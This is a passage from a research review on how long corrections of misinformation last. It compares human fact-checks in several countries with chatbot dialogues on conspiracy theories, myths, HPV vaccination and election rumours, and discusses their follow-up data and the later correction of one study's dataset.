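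Other researchers worry that efforts against misinformation make people doubt accurate information. In the United States, Hoes and colleagues found that the fact-check emphasising the politician lowered the perceived accuracy of true statements by 0.11 points, while the one emphasising the claim had no significant effect. In Poland, the fact-check emphasising the claim lowered it by 0.16 points, and the one emphasising the politician had no significant effect. It is therefore hard to say which kind is safer.

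Among Americans, fact-checks lowered belief in false statements much more than in true ones, so discernment improved. The media tips and the news coverage of misinformation did not improve it. In Poland, none of the interventions clearly improved discernment, and it got worse with news coverage that gave no sense of how rare misinformation is. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small loss of belief in true claims could outweigh the benefit of a larger drop in belief in false ones. In the United States, though, the added doubt about true claims disappeared within a week, as did the benefit.

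Corrections of a single claim seem to carry less of this risk, but they can affect closely related claims. In the American and British pandemic panels, the fact-checks had almost no effect on belief in unrelated true statements. However, one of the articles denied that China had created the virus as a bioweapon, and people who had read the fact-checks were also less inclined to believe that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, by 0.31 points in the United States and 0.44 in Britain. These effects were larger than the average effects on the four claims that the articles addressed. The researchers had classed the laboratory claim as false when they designed the surveys, but later reclassified it as unresolved. Readers had apparently applied a sound verdict on the bioweapon claim to a related question that it did not settle.

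### What differs between countries

The direction of the initial effect hardly varies between countries. Fact-checks lowered false beliefs in all four countries that Porter and Wood studied, and in the United States, Britain and Canada during the pandemic. In China, Zhou, He and colleagues found the same among 660 university students who read two false stories from the social network Weibo (*Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, 2026). Students who saw no fact-check did not change their minds. The researchers measured beliefs a second time directly after the first, so their result covers only the initial effect.

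The size of the effect varies between countries, often for reasons that have little to do with national culture. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19. Some of the false posts had a short comment from another user saying that the post was wrong, with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check. These comments lowered belief in the false posts by 0.08 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale in India, by 0.08 to 0.10 in Brazil and by 0.01 to 0.07 in the United Kingdom. The effect on belief was statistically significant only in India, and only when the comment included a link. The comments did not make people doubt true posts.

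The results don't show that Indians are easier to correct than Britons. The differences between the countries were not statistically significant, participants in each country saw different posts, and British participants believed so little of the misinformation that the comments had almost no belief to reduce. Altay and colleagues did not run a follow-up, which would have been very hard to do. If 39% of the smaller Brazilian effect remained after two weeks, the difference would be about 0.03 points, and detecting it reliably would take roughly twenty times as many people as they had.

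Porter and colleagues tested more directly whether people in some countries are generally more open to correction. They checked whether countries with large effects on the two shared vaccine claims also had large effects on their own local claims. Effects on the shared claims did not meaningfully predict effects on the local ones, which suggests that the particular claim and fact-check matter more than the country.

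Hong Kong is the clearest exception. None of the interventions Hoes and colleagues tested there had a significant effect, although the results pointed in similar directions to those in the United States and Poland. Only 9% of the Hong Kong participants were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two samples, and the researchers think younger people may already have had more experience with corrections. They also suggest that political opinion in Hong Kong has been settled for years, but their data cannot separate the two explanations.

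Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries, and they follow no single pattern. In the American pandemic panel, the fact-checks reduced false beliefs by more points among people who approved of President Trump than among those who disapproved, mainly because his supporters believed the claims more to begin with. Relative to that starting level, their beliefs fell less. In the ten-country study, the third of participants most sceptical of vaccines responded least to the corrections.

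Wack and colleagues also found a possible national difference in what people think their compatriots believe. Three weeks after reading that a claim was false, participants estimated that about 2 more in every 100 of their fellow citizens would believe it than would believe a new false claim. The effect was clearest among Americans and was not significant in France or South Africa. Readers may take a published correction as a sign that many people had believed the claim.

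Researchers know much less about whether corrections fade at different speeds in different countries. The effects faded in much the same way in the American and British panels, even though the pandemic was a more partisan issue in the United States. Hoes and colleagues ran their follow-up only in the United States. The seven-country follow-up combines India and Indonesia with France and Germany, and even the combined result is too imprecise to be statistically significant, so ranking those countries by how long corrections last would be unwise. The evidence on durability in Argentina and Nigeria comes from Porter and Wood's study.

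### Six months of fact-checks on WhatsApp

All these experiments showed participants fact-checks once or twice within a survey, but fact-checking organisations hope for readers who come back. Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, tested repeated exposure in South Africa with Africa Check. They recruited social media users through Facebook advertisements, and for six months Africa Check sent some of them three fact-checks every two weeks on WhatsApp. A control group received none.

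The researchers varied the format. Some people got a text message with a one-sentence summary of each fact-check and a link to the article. Others got a podcast of four to six minutes, one of six to eight minutes, or a version of the longer podcast in which the hosts empathized with people misled by fear or concern for their families. Most participants also took a monthly quiz on the fact-checks and earned more if they answered most questions correctly.

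After six months, participants given these paid quizzes answered about 50% of questions on recent fact-checks correctly, compared with 40% in the control group. They also became slightly better at judging claims that Africa Check had not covered. Their ability to tell two true news stories from two false ones improved by 0.06 standard deviations, and their scepticism towards four well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They got better at telling the news stories apart because they doubted the false ones more. Their belief in the true stories did not change systematically, in contrast to what Hoes and colleagues found with brief posts.

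Text messages, the cheapest format, improved discernment about as much as the empathetic podcast and more than the other two podcasts, although people clicked on only about 11% of the links. In the text-message group, an index of beliefs and self-reported behaviour about COVID-19, including willingness to get vaccinated and wear a mask, rose by 0.16 standard deviations. Porter and colleagues had speculated that a single fact-check might be too little to change vaccination intentions, and this result gives their idea some support. However, the result is based on self-reports, and the podcasts had no such effect.

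Nearly half of the participants dropped out before the final survey. Bowles and colleagues found similar dropout rates in all the groups, which makes serious bias less likely, but those who stayed were unusually committed and completed 88% of the monthly quizzes on average. The final survey took place as the six months ended, so it measures the effect of a steady supply of fact-checks and cannot show how much of that effect remains after the supply stops.

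Getting people to follow the fact-checks was harder. A smaller group received the same fact-checks but took monthly quizzes about popular culture instead. They engaged much less and showed little improvement in discernment. The payments were small, averaging the equivalent of about $10 per person over the study, and seem to have created some interest that did not depend on money. When the researchers offered a free subscription to Africa Check's podcast for the period after the payments ended, about 89% of those paid to follow the fact-checks accepted, compared with about 75% of the control group.

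## How long corrections by language models last

Costello and colleagues found that nearly all of the effect of a conversation with a chatbot remained after two months. If the effect had faded as fast as that of the vaccine fact-checks, which had a half-life of about 10 days, less than 2% would have remained. Their finding is the main evidence that corrections by language models last, but it comes from a single experiment whose data the researchers have since had to correct. Later experiments provide much more evidence about the initial effect of such conversations than about how much of it remains.

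### Two months after one conversation

The experiment began with 1,055 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. They rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories and were then asked to describe one they believed. By the original count, 72% described a theory that qualified for the study. Most of the others believed in none or described something that GPT-4 Turbo did not class as a conspiracy theory. A few rated their theory below 50, and for a few others the model had summarised the theory wrongly.

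Immediately after the conversation, belief in the chosen theory had fallen by 16.8 points more in the dialogue group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The often-quoted 20% is the same change in relative terms, since belief fell by 21% in the dialogue group and by 1% in the control group. About 27% of the dialogue group ended up below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so for most people the conversation added doubt without making them reject the theory.

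The researchers worried that the list of 15 theories had prompted some people to name one they hardly believed. In the second experiment, with 2,286 Americans, they replaced the list with a definition of a conspiracy theory and asked participants whether they found any such theory compelling. They also disabled copying and pasting to prevent participants from submitting chatbot text. The dialogue lowered belief by 12.3 points more than the control chat (10.1 to 14.7). In a smaller test on Lucid, a survey platform whose respondents tend to pay less attention, the difference was 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1).

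The dialogue had some effect even on people with firmly held beliefs. Among those who considered their theory most important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points, although the confidence interval, from 0.3 to 11.4, nearly reaches zero. Among people in the top tenth for conspiracy beliefs in general, it fell by 9.1 points. The effect did not differ significantly between 12 kinds of theory. Belief fell by 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.

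These figures describe the initial effect. Only the first experiment had follow-ups, and at both of them average belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. After two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31.

The paper describes this as a change in belief, not as a change in the gap between the two groups, so we can calculate how much of the effect lasted only by assuming that belief in the control group stayed level. If it did, the data rule out a loss of more than about 2.3 of the original 16.8 points, or 14%, which is strong evidence that the effect lasts.

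Dropout weakens the result somewhat. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and when Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). If this is the two-month figure, retention was about 76% and the half-life about 150 days. At the bottom of the interval, retention would be 56% and the half-life more than 70 days, still seven times as long as for the vaccine fact-checks. The assumption is cautious but not the worst case, since people who resented the conversation could have ended up believing their theory more strongly than before.

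The recalculated figure is also weak evidence that the effect may have faded slightly. If 14% of the participants contributed nothing to an average effect of 12.7 points, the effect among the others must have been about 14.8 points, a little below the initial 16.8. The two estimates come from different statistical models, so the gap may not reflect real fading, but finding no significant change doesn't show that the effect stayed the same.

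About 60% of the participants had the dialogue, so the two-month result comes from roughly 390 people who discussed their theory and came back. The result is also an average across all their theories. Corrections may have lasted longer for theories about the moon landing than for theories about the 2020 election, or the reverse.

Ethan Porter, a co-author of the four-country and ten-country fact-check studies, had seen how quickly fact-checks fade. He had no part in the experiment. Science's *AI chatbot shows promise in talking people out of conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that he was impressed that the dialogue "worked so well for so long".

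### The correction of the record

In June 2026 the journal Science, which had published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. Journals use such notices to warn readers of a problem that they are still examining. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the researchers had applied their criteria for excluding participants inconsistently between the paper and the published analysis, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the paper's numbers hard for others to reproduce.

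Costello and colleagues rebuilt the analysis from the raw data and reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and "substantive size". According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, they had told the journal about the problems themselves a month earlier. Costello said that none of the findings would change, but the journal had not finished checking at that point.

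Costello and colleagues released the final corrected data on 29 September 2026. After screening, the data include 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses included the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 believers in the original paper.

The correction to the paper affected the second experiment more than the first. The percentages in the original paper imply about 762 qualifying participants in the first experiment and 1,477 in the second, so the samples shrank by about 2% and 9%, respectively. The follow-ups belong to the first experiment, so the screening problem had little effect on the durability result. The spliced rows could still have changed individual numbers.

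The corrected summary doesn't give updated values for the 16.8 and 12.3 points. Those numbers, and the retention figures calculated from them above, come from the original analysis, so they are best treated as approximate.

Other experiments make it unlikely that data errors produced the initial effect. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, while the control group's belief fell by 1.4. Adjusted for starting beliefs, the difference between the groups was 13.1 points (9.7 to 16.5), which lies between the two original estimates. That experiment also removed parts of the dialogue one at a time to see which mattered.

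No comparable evidence supports the two-month result. Nyhan did not mention a later survey, and the figures in *Just the Facts* are for beliefs measured directly after the conversation.

### Other theories, including some only days old

Researchers have since tried dialogues on beliefs that seem harder to change. In an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, conversations with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief compared with two control conditions. Participants who began with an unfavourable opinion of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

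In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied a belief that prominent politicians were still repeating. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. In one version of the dialogue, the model tailored its information to the participant's claim. In the other, it also appealed to the participant's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated dialogue and with a plain statement that the claim was wrong. There was no significant difference between the two versions.

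The most convinced participants changed the most. This is encouraging only if they changed more than equally convinced people in the control groups, since regression to the mean would affect both. The paper's summary reports no follow-up. A follow-up would have been especially useful because participants were likely to hear the claim again many times during the campaign.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested dialogues about recent events, which lacked the decades of investigations and rebuttals available for old conspiracy theories. One experiment ran between 3 and 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first included 472 people who held a conspiratorial view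 of the event, and the second 1,042. Participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

Compared with an irrelevant chat, the dialogue lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points after the assassination attempt on Trump and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death, roughly half the effect for established theories. It also worked better than a static list of facts, which bears on whether the conversation itself is needed.

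Lack of evidence may be part of the explanation. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts and logic than in dialogues about older theories. It more often urged caution while information was scarce, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued much as it did against older theories, but the effect was hardly larger, so differences between the participants may also matter. The researchers included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial, and average belief across the three measures was about 64 points in both experiments. These participants had less belief to lose than those in *Just the Facts*, who started at about 80.

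Some people also leave a seven-minute conversation early. In the Trump experiment, 32 participants left during the dialogue, compared with 3 during the chat about cats and dogs and none during the list of facts. The researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged, so their estimates account for the dropouts.

#### What the later surveys asked

Costello, Rabb and colleagues contacted the participants again one to two months later to test whether the dialogue had made them more sceptical of other conspiracy theories. They did not ask about the original event that people had discussed, so the follow-ups don't measure how much of that correction lasted.

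In September 2024, police arrested a second gunman who had been waiting for Trump. Of the 462 believers assigned to a group in the first experiment, 270 answered questions about the new incident. Compared with the others, those who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84). The result was similar for the belief that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

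The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and preregistered. About a month after the dialogues, 872 believers answered questions about a shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan. Those who had discussed Kirk's death with the model rated conspiratorial explanations of the attack only 0.5 points lower on average than the others did (interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). They rated general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, 3.3 points lower (0.1 to 6.6). When the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up, this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

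The team also found that about 12% of each person's change of mind about Kirk's death carried over to their beliefs about the church attack a month later, and 19% to their general conspiracy beliefs. These figures measure how far scepticism spread to other beliefs, not how much of the original change lasted. In the 2024 experiment, belief in the 15 listed theories fell by about 3 points right after a dialogue on one theory, less than a fifth of the 16.8-point fall in belief in the discussed theory. Carry-over of 12% to 19% could therefore occur even if the effect on the original belief had not faded.

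The carry-over figures are also correlations. They include people in the control groups who changed their minds for other reasons, and something else about a person could have influenced both the change and the later answers. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

Participants in such surveys may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite earlier work finding that this is not a serious problem in anonymous online experiments, and they think it implausible that anyone would still remember, one or two months later, what the researchers wanted. The argument about memory is strongest for their own follow-ups, where the questions did not refer to the earlier conversation. It is weaker for the 2024 experiment, where people saw the same sentence about their own theory each time, which could have reminded some of them of the conversation and its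 purpose.

### Correcting a belief and teaching a skill

A dialogue that taught people how to judge evidence might help them reject later false claims on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for such learning in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. Over a month, 67 participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed their judgements with an AI system, and then judged new items alone. Their performance improved by 21% on average with the system's help. By the fourth week, their unaided performance on new items had fallen by about 15%.

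The researchers conclude that the help did not build lasting skill and may have weakened it. The study had 67 people, so the size of the decline is uncertain, and boredom can also make people worse at a task they repeat for a month. Still, the result is a reason not to expect that a person who has changed their mind about one claim will be better at spotting other false claims.

The South African WhatsApp users, by contrast, became slightly better at judging new stories after six months of fact-checks and paid quizzes. This suggests that regular practice, with a reason to pay attention, can build some skill regardless of who provides the material.

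### Political persuasion fades sooner

Language models can also change political opinions, but a large study found that much of this effect faded. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When they contacted some participants again one month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

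Converted into half-lives, these figures can stand beside those for fact-checks and conspiracy dialogues, although each calculation assumes exponential decay from only two measurements.

| Study | What people received | Follow-up after | Retention | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | Human fact-checks of vaccine rumours | 2 weeks | 39% | 10 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI conversations on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
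| Costello and colleagues, counting dropouts as unchanged | AI dialogues on the participant's own conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 76% | About 150 days |

The effects of the political conversations seem to have lasted about twice as long as those of the vaccine fact-checks, but the fact-check figure is too imprecise to show that the difference is real. The gap between both of them and the conspiracy dialogues is much less likely to be due to chance.

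Most people who might deploy a chatbot would want it to correct things like a rumour about a vaccine or a voting deadline, rather than someone's favourite conspiracy theory. The half-life of those corrections could be weeks or many months, depending on what made the effects of the conspiracy dialogues last.

### Why conspiracy beliefs might hold better

One possible explanation is that a conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, while a political attitude depends on how someone weighs many considerations. Someone may believe that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. If they learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, their belief weakens and stays weaker unless they forget this or find another reason. An opinion about the minimum wage doesn't depend on a single reason like this. A chatbot can bring the arguments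 for one side to mind, but a month later the person may think of the arguments for the other side again, even if they have forgotten nothing.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because fact-checks also deal with factual claims and their effects fade within weeks. Conversation alone cannot explain it either, since participants in the political experiments had one too. Unlike the fact-checks and the political experiments, the conspiracy dialogues had participants choose the claim, supply their own evidence for it and then read a reply to that evidence. People probably remember an answer to their own argument better than an answer to someone else's. If most fading is forgetting, as the one-month study of myths by Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggests, better memory could account for much of the difference.

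Another explanation is that people hear the opposing case less often for conspiracy theories than for political issues, which stay in the news while each side keeps making its arguments. Most people rarely come across new claims about the moon landing, although committed believers may follow channels that repeat them. If so, the effects of dialogues about the 2020 election should have faded faster than those of dialogues about older events. Other researchers can check this because the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released include both the two-month ratings and a topic label for each theory. They would have only about 30 returning participants per topic on average, enough to detect a collapse in one topic but not a modest difference.

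The choice of model probably matters more for a correction's initial effect than for how long it lasts. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini, all considerably weaker than the best current models. A stronger model can find better evidence and make fewer mistakes, which should help it change more minds at first. Whether people still remember its answer two months later depends more on how well the answer fits their own reasons and on what they hear in the meantime.

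An experiment could separate these explanations by varying who chooses the claim. Half of the participants would discuss a false belief of their own choice with a model, and the other half would discuss a current rumour that they believed but the researchers had chosen. If the corrections kept most of their effect for two months in both groups, the conspiracy result would apply to everyday misinformation. If they did so only in the first group, a health agency using a chatbot against a new rumour would have to expect the effect to fade and plan to repeat the correction.

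## Tests that put the two side by side

Corrections in conspiracy dialogues seem to last far longer than human fact-checks. To find out whether the conversation is the reason, researchers have to randomly assign people to one kind of correction or the other. A few experiments come close to this, but most compare the language model with something other than a professional fact-check, and researchers contacted participants again in only three.

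### Why one record cannot be subtracted from the other

Costello and colleagues gave believers about eight minutes of tailored conversation on a theory they chose, while Porter and colleagues showed a general sample a short article or video about rumours the researchers had picked. The two teams also used different scales and waited different lengths of time before following up.

A rough conversion shows how much these differences matter. The dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale, or 17% of the scale. The vaccine fact-checks improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a scale whose ends are three points apart, or 5%, so the dialogue looks about three times as strong. But everyone in the conspiracy analysis believed the theory, while on average only about 44% of the vaccine control group believed the two claims used in every country. If the fact-checks changed only believers'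 minds, their effect among believers was about 12% of the scale, and the dialogue was only 1.4 times as strong.

The four-country study by Porter and Wood could even put fact-checks ahead of the dialogue. Its fact-checks moved the average participant by at least 15% of the scale. If half of the participants believed the claims and only they moved, the effect among believers would be 30%, nearly twice that of the dialogue.

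These assumptions favour the fact-checks. People who already reject a claim can become surer that it is false, and in the vaccine study the participants most sceptical of vaccines responded least. Still, the dialogue could be three times as strong as a fact-check or little more than half as strong, depending on the study and assumption used.

Comparing the remaining effects requires another guess, about what happened to the effect of the vaccine fact-checks between two weeks and two months.

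### A dialogue against a textbook passage

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, avoided most of these problems by testing both kinds of correction in one experiment. They asked 375 adults to rate 16 popular misconceptions about psychology on a scale from 0 to 100. These included that people learn best in their preferred "learning style" and that we use only 10% of our brains. Each participant then explained why they believed their highest-rated statement, for which the average rating was about 91.

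The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to a three-round dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received their rating and reasons. Another third read a passage of about 625 words on the same misconception, in the style of a psychology textbook. The rest chatted with the model about pets, firefighters or health care.

The table shows how much lower belief was in the two corrected groups than in the group with the irrelevant chat, after adjusting for people's first ratings.

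| Correction | Immediately | 10 days | 2 months | Retention at 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | 36.6 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 55% |
| Textbook passage | 26.8 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 44% |

The dialogue led the passage by 9.8 points at first, 12.2 after 10 days and 8.1 after two months. The two-month lead was no longer statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1.1 points in the passage's favour to 17.3 in the dialogue's. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the two groups converged and that the dialogue's advantage needs reinforcement to last.

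The data only weakly support that conclusion. After two months the dialogue still had more than 80% of its original lead. Among people who completed every survey, average belief rose by nearly the same amount in both groups between the end of the session and the last survey, 4.8 points in the dialogue group and 4.3 in the textbook group. With about 100 people per group at that stage, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a lead only if it was at least 11 points, so the dialogue may have kept its whole advantage or lost it.

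The dialogue probably looked better against these passages than it would have against a fact-check. Corbett and Tangen describe the passages as refutations, but their prompt told the language model that wrote them to address each misconception indirectly, "without explicitly mentioning or refuting it". A reader could finish a passage about how memory works without noticing that it contradicted the idea of memory as a video recording. An article that opened with the claim and the verdict, as Full Fact's do, might have narrowed or closed the 10-point gap. Because a model wrote the passages, the experiment also does not compare AI with human writing.

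Judging by retention, the effect of even this indirect passage had a half-life of about 50 days, compared with about 70 for the dialogue and 10 for the vaccine fact-checks. Everyone who held a given misconception read the same passage, and nobody answered their questions, so neither tailoring nor conversation can explain why its effect lasted five times as long as that of the fact-checks. The topic may be part of the reason, since few people come across new arguments for learning styles in the news. The participants had also just written down their reasons for the belief, which may have made the passage more memorable. Both conditions also held for many of the conspiracy dialogues, so the chatbot may not account for all of their durability.

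#### The control group changed its mind as well

Belief among people who had only the irrelevant chat fell from 89 points to 85 by the end of the session, 78 after 10 days and 75 after two months, although nobody had corrected them. Much of this is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating out of 16. The regression may have taken days to appear because people who have just given a rating tend to repeat it. A before-and-after comparison would include this 14-point drop in the correction's effect, and the drop is nearly as large as the whole effect of the original conspiracy dialogue.

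The drop also casts doubt on the retention figures for the conspiracy dialogues, which are based on the assumption that belief in the control group stayed level. If belief in that group fell by 5 points over those two months, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 16.8 points to about 12, and retention would be 70%. Any fall should have been smaller than in the misconceptions experiment, because Costello and colleagues didn't select the highest of many ratings. Follow-up ratings from their control group would show how much belief fell, if at all.

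### Chatbots against government leaflets

In a larger trial, a chatbot did no better than ordinary public health information. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were old enough for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not received it. HPV can cause cervical and throat cancer. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of having the child vaccinated within 12 months at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

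About a week later, one group read 589 to 680 words of their own government's material on the vaccine. Two other groups talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and received each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot answered one group in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and with the other it kept to three sentences at a time in a conversational tone. All three groups had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting. A control group received nothing.

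The researchers deliberately chose a strong comparison. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Sehgal points out that a chatbot could easily have looked successful against a weak alternative or none. An earlier American trial found that a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and its researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

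This table shows how many points higher intention was in each group than in the control group.

| Message | Immediately | 15 days | 45 days | Retention at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 44% |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 31% |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 35% |

At 45 days, only the government material had a statistically significant effect, but the chatbot in its usual style narrowly missed significance, with an effect of 3.7 points and a confidence interval from just below zero to 7.5. When Sehgal and colleagues compared the groups directly, the government material was ahead of the two chatbots by 2.2 and 2.9 points, and chance could explain either difference. The only significant gap between a chatbot and the material was the immediate one of 5.1 points, where the conversational version did worse. Penn LDI's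 *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, from the University of Pennsylvania's institute of health economics, therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it reports that the chatbot's effect faded while the effect of the material held.

The trial therefore gives no sign that the effects of a short chatbot conversation last longer than those of a good leaflet, and slight evidence that they fade sooner. Dropout could have hidden a worse result for the chatbots. In the intervention session, 39 and 33 parents in the two chatbot groups started the survey but left without giving a rating, compared with 9 who had the government material. The researchers estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent, which works only if parents who left because they disliked the chatbot were otherwise like those who stayed.

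The outcome was parents' intention to vaccinate rather than their belief in a false claim. Their reasons for not vaccinating included that their child was not sexually active and that it was a family decision, and a correction is unlikely to persuade someone whose reason isn't a factual mistake. Still, all three messages reduced the average importance that parents gave to a list of 13 reasons. None of them significantly increased the number of children that parents said they had vaccinated by day 45, but few parents could have been expected to arrange an appointment by then, and the trial was too small to detect a modest rise.

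#### Why the two trials disagree

The dialogue did better than static text on psychology myths but not on the HPV vaccine. One likely reason is the quality of the text. Health agencies write leaflets to persuade parents, whereas the textbook passages avoided the point. The leaflets also covered several concerns at once, while the chatbot received only a parent's main concern. Parents wrote only 63 words on average in the HPV conversations, which gave the model little to respond to.

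Tailoring may also matter less for decisions with several causes than for a single mistaken belief. In an exploratory analysis, Sehgal and colleagues found that intentions were higher after conversations that emphasised evidence, trusted experts and the benefit to the community, and lower after those with more personalised empathy. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have responded with more empathy to parents who were already reluctant.

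#### Fast at first, then slowly

Both trials measured the effect three times, so we can check whether it decayed exponentially. In the HPV trial, the government material lost 55% of its effect in the first 15 days. At that rate, only 1.3 points would have remained by day 45, but the measured effect was 5.9 points (interval 2.1 to 9.7). The textbook passage lost 37% of its effect in 10 days. At that rate, 6% would have remained after two months, but 44% did.

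In both trials, the effects dropped quickly and later levelled off. Part of the immediate effect may be only a response to a message people have just read, while the rest is a change of mind that fades slowly. If vaccine fact-checks follow the same pattern, a half-life of 10 days underestimates how much of their effect would remain after two months, and so overstates the advantage of the conspiracy dialogues. The pandemic panels limit the size of this error, since at most about a third of the effect remained in them after five to eight weeks.

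### Verdicts from ChatGPT and from fact-checkers

Only one of these experiments used real human fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw the headlines alone, some saw them with human fact-checks, and some saw them with short verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

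The researchers measured discernment as the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points (12 to 24). Discernment was 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's verdicts than with no fact-check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human fact-checks also made people 9 points better at choosing which headlines to share, but ChatGPT's verdicts did not.

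The reason lies mainly in the true headlines. Human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 16 points and left belief in false ones largely unchanged, so nearly all of their benefit came from confirming accurate news. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other two. Its mistakes lowered belief in the true headlines it called false by 13 points and raised belief in the false headlines it was uncertain about by 9 points.

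The experiment shows that those particular verdicts were worse than human ones, but not that people resist corrections from a machine, because the two sets of verdicts differed so much in content. The labels also differed, because DeVerna and colleagues told one group that its verdicts came from ChatGPT but did not tell the other group that people had written theirs. Participants did not converse with ChatGPT, and the researchers did not follow up with them.

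Newer models give readers much more evidence for judging headlines. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, question a chatbot about them and rate them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and cited news sources. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, although people also followed the chatbot when it was wrong. No group read human fact-checks, so the study doesn't show whether the newer chatbot would match the 18-point gain that human fact-checkers achieved. The researchers also took the second rating immediately, so they didn't measure how long the changes lasted.

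### The same material as an article or a chat

A dialogue and an article usually contain different information, so either the information or the format could explain a difference in their effects. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) kept the core information the same. They tested prebunking, or refuting a false claim before people encounter it in full, on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

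GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours that non-citizens had voted in large numbers or that the voter rolls were full of dead people. Some participants read the articles. Others talked to a chatbot that presented the same material in a fixed order, asked what they thought and answered their questions. Control groups received an article or a chat about voting plans and the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two published articles supporting the rumours and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10.

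Across both formats, prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 points when the researchers contacted people again after the election, one to three weeks later. About 63% of the effect remained. The article lowered agreement by 0.66 points at first and 0.48 later, and the chatbot lowered it by 0.29 at first and 0.16 later.

The article did better on both dates, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers were mainly interested in the chatbot, so they assigned only about one in nine participants to the article. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.31 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.87. The data rule out a large advantage for the chatbot, but they can't show that the two formats work equally well or which format's effect fades faster.

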